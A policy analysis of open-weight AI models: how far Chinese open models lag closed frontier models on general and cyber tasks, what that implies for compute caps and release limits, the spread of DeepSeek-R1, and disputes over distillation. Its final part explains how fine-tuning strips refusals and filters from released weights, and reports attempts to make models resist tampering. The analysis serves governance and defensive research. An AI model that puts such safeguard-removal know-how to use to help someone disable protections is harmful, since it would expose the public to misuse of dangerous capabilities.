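The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the American government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

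CAISI borrows its method from the scoring of school exams. It gives each model one ability, θ, and each question one difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then fits these numbers to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On its published scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points weaker solves it about 9% of the time. A single ability score makes models easy to rank but hides any unevenness in what a model can do, so CAISI fits cyber tasks separately.

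CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The British government's testers reached the same four-month figure for GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks, which weakens any suspicion, at least for that field, that an American agency is exaggerating the American lead. Such suspicion has some basis, because when NIST announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, the Commerce Secretary used it to declare that "American AI dominates".

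Those testers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI first gave them 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI then tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

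AISI's headline figure of four to seven months comes from these comparisons. It doesn't quite cover V4-Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few. It concludes that the gap has narrowed, since its unpublished tests found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025.

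Kimi K3 came out that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models, but gives no lag in months. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

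Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the latest cyber estimate. In October 2026, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had the highest score of any open model on a cyber version of the ECI. Closed models had reached that score six to seven months earlier. It is therefore hard to say that the cyber gap is still narrowing, though the two institutes use different tests.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
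|---|---|---|
| ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Average over scores | 3.5 |
| ECI, January to May 2026 | Average over days | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| US government, all fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| US government, all fields | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| US government, cyber | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| UK government, narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 |
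| UK government, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| Cyber version of the ECI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Leading open models | about 7 |

The figure of 3.4 comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) and measures the time since a closed model first reached the same score on Artificial Analysis's commercial index. The looser estimate by Bengio and colleagues, less than a year, is consistent with all of these. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on other groups' data, and that range seems about right for planning an agreement. Anyone relying on the three-month figure should keep in mind that its method was generous.

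### Why a dangerous capability may have its own lag

AISI warns against applying its cyber figure to other capabilities, because it tested only cyber. Biology results support this caution. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model nearly matched the company's best closed model on practical biology tests, but it scores 140.8 on the ECI, well below the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, which came out nearly four months earlier.

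Some general benchmarks have become too easy to separate the leading models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI recorded 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. Averaging the two kinds of test understates the gap in writing exploits.

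Private tests can show a larger gap than public ones. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 stood between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which would mean a lag of two months at most. It scored six points below GPT-5.5 on a public benchmark of software repairs, but 36 points below on a private test that CAISI wrote, where it also scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. The private test is harder, which probably explains part of the difference.

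Partial scores can instead understate the gap. UK AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, which awards credit for each stage of an attack. The last stage, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine, matters most to a criminal. K3 reached it on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on 20 on average. Moonshot claimed that K3 was competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5 at optimising code for GPUs, according to Country News. Both the test result and the claim may be right, because a model can be close to the frontier in ordinary engineering and far from it in the most damaging kind of hacking.

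The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's shortfall. This is plausible because closed models often refuse to write exploits, so they produce few examples for another model to learn from. If it is right, the lag would be longest in the fields where closed models refuse most, and refusals would protect against imitation as well as direct misuse. But developers can also train for a skill themselves. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains, including those in cyber skills, came from post-training. A few months of post-training focused on one field could shorten the lag there without changing it much in others.

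The lag also doesn't measure how dangerous an open model is. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Closed models were six or seven months ahead of it, but this made no difference to users with an unpatched browser.

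### Who publishes near the open frontier

Most of the strongest open models of 2025 and 2026 came from China. The table lists the main developers, with ECI scores and estimates of training compute that Epoch AI published in October 2025 and May 2026. It has no figures for the newest models and leaves out many developers of smaller models.

| State | Developer | Open-weight models | ECI score | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) |
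|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 to K3 | 151.6 (K2.6) | 5.8 (K2.5) |
| China | Z.ai | GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.3 | 146.6 (GLM-5) | 4.4 (GLM-4.7) |
| China | DeepSeek | R1, V3.2, V4 | 146.5 (V3.2) | 9.7 (V4-Pro) |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen3 | 145.8 | 4.8 |
| China | MiniMax | M2, M3 | no score | no estimate |
| United States | OpenAI | gpt-oss | 140.8 | 4.9 |
| United States | Meta | Llama 4 | 130.6 (Scout) | 4.1 (Scout) |
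| United States | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, Gemma 4 | no score | 2.3 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| France | Mistral | Magistral Small | no score | no estimate |

The leading Chinese developer changes every few months. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 the most capable in April 2026. In June, WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) reported that Z.ai's model scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, with MiniMax and DeepSeek tied on 44. Kimi K3 followed in July. A rule that restrained only one of these companies would delay the next strong release by a few months at most.

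Companies sometimes hold back weights on their own. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but withheld the weights while it completed safety work. By mid-October, GLM-5.3 was the top open model on the cyber index.

A limit on releasing weights would have to bind both the United States and China today. Only Chinese companies have led in open-weight models recently, but American companies own the strongest closed models and could publish them at any time. Meta did something similar as the leading publisher of open-weight models in 2024, though it kept its strong Muse Spark model of April 2026 closed.

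France is the obvious third state. In 2024 Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for non-commercial use. The company had trained the model with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model scored only 128.5, below the frontier, but a French company has had as much compute as Chinese developers now use to train much better models. If the Chinese methods spread, France would soon matter to a release limit. The count is therefore two states at the frontier, or three with a safety margin. Other states that have published large models could return, such as the United Arab Emirates, whose Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B in 2023.

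The scores also give a rough idea of how much China's participation matters. If Chinese developers had released no open models, and gpt-oss-120b had been the best one left in May 2026, the lag on the stricter test would have been nearly 18 months instead of six, because OpenAI's closed o1 had passed gpt-oss-120b's score in December 2024. This assumes that no American or French company would have filled the gap, though one might well have tried.

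### What the compute figures mean for a training cap

Chinese developers trained their models with modest amounts of compute. The largest estimate for an open Chinese model is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10^25, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. Proposed and actual rules often use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as the American executive order of 2023 did, which is about ten times the estimate for V4-Pro.

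Their companies have had little choice but to work on efficiency. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum in early 2026 that the company had to do so because it lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute," Fortune (2026) reports. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 scales about 2.5 times more efficiently than K2, according to Tom's Hardware. If the claim holds, the same compute cap permits a considerably better model than it did a year earlier.

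K3 is much larger than its predecessors, but its training probably didn't reach 10^26 FLOP either. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives it 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active at a time. As a rule of thumb, the main training run takes 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. At that rate, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. With 30 trillion, it would have used about 1.9 × 10^25.

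Lowering the training-compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would have forbidden Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1-405B, which score about 128 on the ECI, but allowed the more capable Kimi K2.5, which scores 148. It would also have allowed DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose estimated training compute is 3% below the threshold, a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Training compute tracks capability fairly well among models of the same generation, but Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute.

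The 10^24 cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues would have stopped every model in the table that has an estimate. It would have allowed OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model, at 5.5 × 10^23.

A cap near the frontier could even shorten the lag. American labs would have to stop increasing their training compute, while Chinese developers a factor of ten below the cap could continue. The leaders could still improve through better methods, but the followers would have those methods and more compute. If the followers kept publishing weights, the best open model could catch up with the best closed one. Such an agreement would need to limit releases from the start, or the lag that defenders rely on would shrink even with full compliance.

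Z.ai built GLM-5.3 without a new base model, which poses a further problem for caps. The MIRI draft limits post-training compute, so whether GLM-5.3 would have been legal depends on how much Z.ai used. Other states would need Z.ai's records or an inspector in its data centre to find out.

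## What the release of DeepSeek-R1 showed about how capability spreads

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's closed o1 on mathematics and programming. No AI agreement restricted R1, but American export controls aimed to hold back Chinese training, so the case resembles a developer outside an agreement training a model and then releasing its weights. Enough happened in public afterwards to distinguish the effects of the training from those of the release fairly well.

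### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built the model. The company started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which it had published in December 2024 and which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. An early version, R1-Zero, learned to reason this way without any worked examples. Its success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself also learned from examples of readable reasoning and ordinary conversation. It scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1, but 30.1% on a test of factual recall where o1 scored 47.0%.

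DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek (2025) invited users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" and changed the terms of its paid service so that customers could train other models on its answers.

A peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* appeared in Nature on 17 September 2025, and its supplement gave a training cost for the first time. The headline figure of $294,000 covers only the last three training items in the table.

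| Item | GPU-hours (Nvidia H800) | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | about $5.9 million |

Even the total leaves out many costs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) excludes earlier research and test runs. The figure for R1 omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model, and Guo and colleagues describe two other methods they tried and abandoned. The rental price of $2 an hour is also hypothetical, since DeepSeek had to build a cluster and pay staff.

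*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an American model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much computing trial runs can use. To choose one setting, the learning rate, for one stage of fine-tuning, the developers ran four trials at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Together the trials used about 37,000 GPU-hours, nearly as many as the final training of R1.

The training cost that matters for an agreement depends on how a developer gets the capability. The $5.9 million figure is much too low an estimate of what DeepSeek spent to develop the model first, because DeepSeek also had to pay for failed attempts. A follower with the published recipe can skip many of those failures, so the figure is a better guide to the cost of repeating the work, while someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to pay for that training at all.

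US export controls came too late to deny DeepSeek the main chips it used, though they may have limited what it could do next. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek mainly used H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until the United States forbade it in 2023. It trained the base model on 2,048 of them in less than two months. By the same rule of thumb as for Kimi K3, that run would have passed the 10^24 cap in the MIRI draft after a little over two weeks. Going by what Scher and colleagues say about finding data centres, inspectors might or might not have noticed a cluster of that size.

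### The six smaller models

DeepSeek also published six smaller models made by distillation, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and used them to fine-tune four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models. Alibaba and Meta had already published the weights, so DeepSeek did not need their cooperation.

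Guo and colleagues also tested whether a small model could do as well without learning from a larger one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and compared it with a model of the same size that they had distilled from R1.

| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
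| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distillation gave the 32-billion-parameter model most of R1's ability in mathematics. The gain can be narrow, however, since the smallest model beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but did much worse in science and programming. None of the small models matched R1 on these tests, and Guo and colleagues think further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

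The training took very little compute. The examples average 5,355 tokens and total about 4.3 billion, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. Three passes would take about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP for the largest of the six models and 2.5 × 10^21 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Monitoring under the MIRI draft begins at 10^22 FLOP, so none of these runs would have needed approval. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored could complete the largest run in about four days.

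R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took far more compute. If the chips ran as fast as they had during the base model's main training run, the reinforcement learning used about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly over the draft's limit on post-training. This rough estimate suggests that the draft would have forbidden DeepSeek to discover these reasoning skills in this way but let anyone copy them into a smaller model unobserved.

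### Copies, hosts and bans

Foreign companies took up R1 within days. Microsoft offered it on its Azure cloud on 29 January 2025, and Amazon followed a day later. On 18 February the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had fine-tuned to answer questions the Chinese government censors. In April TNG, a consultancy in Munich, merged parts of R1 with parts of a newer DeepSeek-V3. This produced a new model without further training, so counting training compute would not have detected it. By September, according to Scientific American, R1 was the most popular open-weight model on Hugging Face, with 10.9 million downloads. That count includes repeat downloads, but it still implies a great many copies.

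Other researchers rebuilt the method instead of copying the model. By 24 January a group at Berkeley had used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to solve a number puzzle for about $30. The model was far less capable than R1, but the result supported the claim that the method worked. On 28 January Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to recreate the data and code that DeepSeek had kept private.

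Governments meanwhile restricted DeepSeek's own service, mostly because they were worried about what happened to users' data.

| Government | Date in 2025 | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Taiwan | 31 January | Told government agencies not to use the service |
| Australia | 4 February | Barred DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government devices |
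| South Korea | 15 February | Suspended new downloads of the app, until 28 April |

DeepSeek's app sent what people typed to servers in China, and these measures could stop that for the users they covered. But they did not restrict the weights, so an Italian company could still download R1 and run it in Milan. DeepSeek would receive no data from it, so the Italian order would not apply. Microsoft also treated the app and the model differently. Its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that employees could not use the DeepSeek app, while Azure continued to sell access to R1.

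None of the four governments was trying to contain the weights. The nearest thing to an attempt was a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China, which the American senator Josh Hawley introduced on 29 January 2025, nine days after the weights went online. Critics thought it could make downloading R1 a crime. Congress did not pass the bill, which would have applied only to people under American law.

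### A Japanese national model with Chinese weights

The most telling descendant of DeepSeek's work may be Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model. In July 2025 Rakuten (2025) announced that the Japanese government had chosen the company for GENIAC, a programme to strengthen the country's AI industry, mainly by providing computing resources. On 17 March 2026 Rakuten (2026) published the resulting model under an open licence and described it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model.

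Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that users found the name "deepseek_v3" in a configuration file and that Rakuten had said only that it built on the work of the open-source community. The description of *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, a compressed version of the model, lists 671 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3's architecture. After people criticised Rakuten, it added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright, according to the technology site KOCPC.

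Rakuten probably started from DeepSeek's weights, although KOCPC and Coinlive are not strong sources. The copyright notice is better evidence than the shared architecture or the timetable, since a company that had trained its own weights would have less reason to add one. Rakuten could have used DeepSeek's published design and trained its own model from nothing. It may also have had time to do so, since it planned to start work in August 2025 and unveiled the model in December, and DeepSeek's main run had taken less than two months.

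If so, Japan, a close American ally, put public money into adapting a model that a Chinese company had trained under American chip controls. Japan didn't have to break any rule or train anything near the frontier. The fine-tuning might have fallen below any plausible threshold, in which case a treaty that limited only large training runs would not have covered it. A government that has paid to adapt such a model also has a reason to want the next one published, which would make that government harder to bring into an agreement limiting release.

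### The dispute over distillation from closed models

DeepSeek trained its small models on answers from one of its own models and invited others to do the same. The dispute is about companies that do this with closed models against the owners' wishes. They open accounts, collect a large number of answers and train another model on them, while the original weights stay in the owner's data centre. A state can therefore use this method, called distillation, to train its own model from a hosted one without any open release of weights.

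In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI didn't publish evidence that outsiders could check. During peer review at Nature, DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, including any AI-generated text there. Guo and colleagues say some of those web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, but deny including any on purpose.

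The public evidence gives little reason to think that R1 depended on copying OpenAI, though the accusation was never implausible, since DeepSeek has not published its training data. R1-Zero's gains came from rewards for correct answers, and Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small Qwen model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The Qwen model could not have picked up OpenAI's reasoning from the web, yet its AIME score rose from 7.9% to 22.3%. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work showed that its recipe was probably good enough without them.

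Anthropic made a more detailed accusation a year later. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets | Compared with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its small models |
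|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics | About a fifth |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision | About 4 times |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | About 16 times |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies used proxy services that resell access, and that one of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses and other request records, and in Moonshot's case these records matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

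The last column shows that these numbers are large enough to matter, though a single exchange may be much shorter than one of DeepSeek's examples. Only Anthropic has the records, and it published only totals and one approximate prompt, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and has long argued for export controls.

Others questioned whether the practice was wrong. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice, and Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" when a company does it to its own models. Anthropic had also agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, which left it open to a charge of double standards. That charge is fair, but it has no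 bearing on how much capability spreads through distillation, which the parties to an agreement would need to know.

Anthropic claims that the companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but it has much better evidence of the fraud than of this dependence. Measuring Claude's contribution would require comparing each company's model with a version trained without Claude's answers, which nobody outside the companies can do. DeepSeek's own experiments give mixed evidence. At 32 billion parameters, a model trained with a strong teacher did much better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone, but at 671 billion, reinforcement learning without a teacher was enough to bring R1-Zero close to o1 in mathematics. A stronger teacher may therefore matter most to developers who cannot afford a large model of their own.

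Anthropic also argues that distillation on this scale takes advanced chips, so chip controls limit it, but this is only partly right. Training a model with DeepSeek's architecture on the same 800,000 examples three times would take only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, because only 37 billion of its parameters are active at a time. Chips matter much more for training the base model and for reinforcement learning, and some of the exchanges that Anthropic describes were probably meant to supply tasks for reinforcement learning. A developer that wanted only to imitate could download a base model and train it on a hosted closed model's outputs, so open weights and hosted closed models complement each other for a follower.

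The states that could close this channel are those whose companies sell access to the best closed models, at present mainly the United States. They would need help from cloud companies and from the countries where the proxy services operate. Hosts can look for the pattern Anthropic describes, in which hundreds of accounts send thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill. They can also hide a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. But Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek got around this sort of obstacle by asking Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer.

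This complicates the idea of offering outsiders supervised access to make up for a limit on release, because many more people could then collect answers to train on. Tighter checks on customers would help but would make the offer less attractive. A developer that wants its capability to spread can also keep its weights private and invite distillation, which DeepSeek's revised terms already allow for its paid service. A rule against publishing weights wouldn't prevent this unless it also covered the terms on which developers sell access.

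### Which effects needed the release

Suppose DeepSeek had trained R1 and sold access through its app and paid service but never published the weights. The table separates what would probably have happened anyway from what would not.

| Effect | Without the weights |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company had a model close to o1 | Would have happened |
| People abroad used R1 through DeepSeek's service | Would have happened, except where governments blocked it |
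| Other laboratories learned the training method | Would have happened if DeepSeek had still published its paper |
| Outsiders trained small models on R1's answers | Possible through the paid service, as long as DeepSeek allowed it |
| Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 from their own data centres | Would not have happened without a deal with DeepSeek |
| Perplexity and TNG published modified versions | Would not have happened |
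| Rakuten adapted a DeepSeek model for Japan | Would not have happened if DeepSeek had withheld V3 as well |
| People kept using R1 after bans on the app | Would have stopped, apart from evasion |

A government that feared China's own use of advanced AI would have had nearly as much to worry about if DeepSeek had not released R1's weights. The American stock market fell sharply on 27 January 2025, largely because investors learned that a Chinese company could build a model like R1 cheaply, and they might have learned this from DeepSeek's app and paper alone. Publishing the weights mainly made the claim easier to check.

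DeepSeek lost control of the model almost entirely because it released the weights. If it had kept them private, the Chinese government could have ordered it to shut down the service, and foreign governments could have blocked the service about as well as they block other websites. The training method could spread without the weights because researchers could rebuild it from a paper. But they also needed a good base model, and many used one that Alibaba or Meta had published. A rule that stopped only DeepSeek would have left those base models available.

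R1's release is weaker evidence about how dangerous capabilities spread. Guo and colleagues rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's, and no government treated it as a weapon. Japan might have been much slower to adapt a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and Microsoft and Amazon might have refused to host it. A criminal would still have needed only one copy. R1's adoption in January 2025 shows how fast a useful model spreads when few people object.

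Preventing either R1's training or its release would have depended on China. Export controls were the only measure the United States could take without Chinese consent, and DeepSeek already had its chips. A release limit binding on China would have been enough to stop publication, but a training cap would also have required inspectors who could find a cluster of about 2,000 chips. After publication, the number of governments involved grew with every adaptation. To stop Rakuten's model, Japan would have had to forbid a project that its own economy ministry was supporting.

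## What limits remain after release: built-in safeguards and hardware

Rakuten could adapt a DeepSeek model without asking DeepSeek, because nothing in a file of weights keeps it under its developer's control. After a release, any safeguards the developer built into the weights and the cost of the chips that run them still limit what people can do with the model.

Few of the safeguards on closed models still work once a model's weights are released, because anyone with the weights can remove the classifiers that screen requests and cheaply undo the model's training to refuse harmful ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic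 images of child sexual abuse.

Once the refusals are gone, the user has everything the model learned in training. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

### Filtering the training data

The most thorough public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one version on unfiltered text, and for the others they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

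The filter first searched every document for terms on a list built from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. A small classifier could then read the rest and restore those it judged harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s and used less than 1% as much compute as training.

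O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model could have scored 46% by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and wrote a second version that never showed the options side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not fall.

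The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on about 305 million tokens of the missing biology, in up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added only after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the other safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters for models like Rakuten's, because a company that adapted a filtered model without meaning to restore the knowledge would probably pass the gap on to its users.

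The main weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. The researchers reply that anyone who can find the right paper, or has a search tool that can, could use it without the model. That seems to underrate how much a novice gains from having a difficult paper explained. Casper and colleagues make a better argument for filtering. Human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model ignorant of biology may search badly too. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

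Lack of money or chips would hardly stop an attacker. The attempt to restore the missing biology knowledge took about 17 hours on two GPUs and, by the usual rule of thumb, about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. Casper and colleagues think thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting the text might be harder. The experimenters had a ready-made collection of relevant documents, but an attacker would have to assemble one, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that would be.

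The result also may not hold for large models. The test models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped improving them once the models could answer half of the public biology questions. Larger models learn more from each document, so a filter that misses a few documents might fail. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity.

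Filtering may not work at all for hacking, because repairing a security flaw requires understanding it. It looks more promising for biology, where it would also be most useful, because defences there are weakest and the defence-first approach helps least.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to change. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing but harmless text does not. Other methods simulate tampering during training and adjust the model until it can resist the tampering.

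Developers of built-in safeguards often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outsiders have been much more successful at breaking them. According to Casper and colleagues, the best result in outside tests is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

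One advantage of circuit breaking over filtering is that it makes it harder for a model to use dangerous text that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining the two protected against several kinds of attack better than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the dangerous information. The researchers also tried training on false biology written by another AI model, hoping to fill the gap in the model's knowledge with errors. This often raised the model's score on the dangerous questions, perhaps because even false biology taught it how such questions work.

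Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make tampering tedious. This might help a good deal against someone who downloads a model out of curiosity or anger, but it would do little against a patient group with one competent programmer.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing a model, a developer can test how dangerous others could make it by trying to make it dangerous itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The altered model nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI published the weights even though it accepted that doing so could add to the biological capabilities available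 to the public.

The method is good because OpenAI has more chips and skill than almost any attacker, so its result should be near the worst that outsiders could do at the time of release. But techniques improve afterwards, and the developer cannot make the release decision again. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the research institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

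An agreement that required tests before release would benefit from copying OpenAI's method, because a model that refuses every harmful request would look safe in an ordinary test even if someone could remove the refusals in an afternoon.

### What developers do at present

Casper and colleagues read the technical documents of ten widely used families of open models, one from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads in October 2025.

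| Safeguard | Developers whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | None |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 (OpenAI) |
| Release in stages | None |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | None |

Five of the six in the first row are American (Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI), and the sixth is Alibaba. DeepSeek's report on R1 and Z.ai's on GLM-4.5 don't mention the subject. Companies that don't mention it may still have done something, and those that do may have done little, since some of the six described only how they chose text for later fine-tuning. Moonshot AI's more recent *Kimi K3* model card gives scores on dozens of capability tests but no results on misuse or tampering, though the company also published a longer report.

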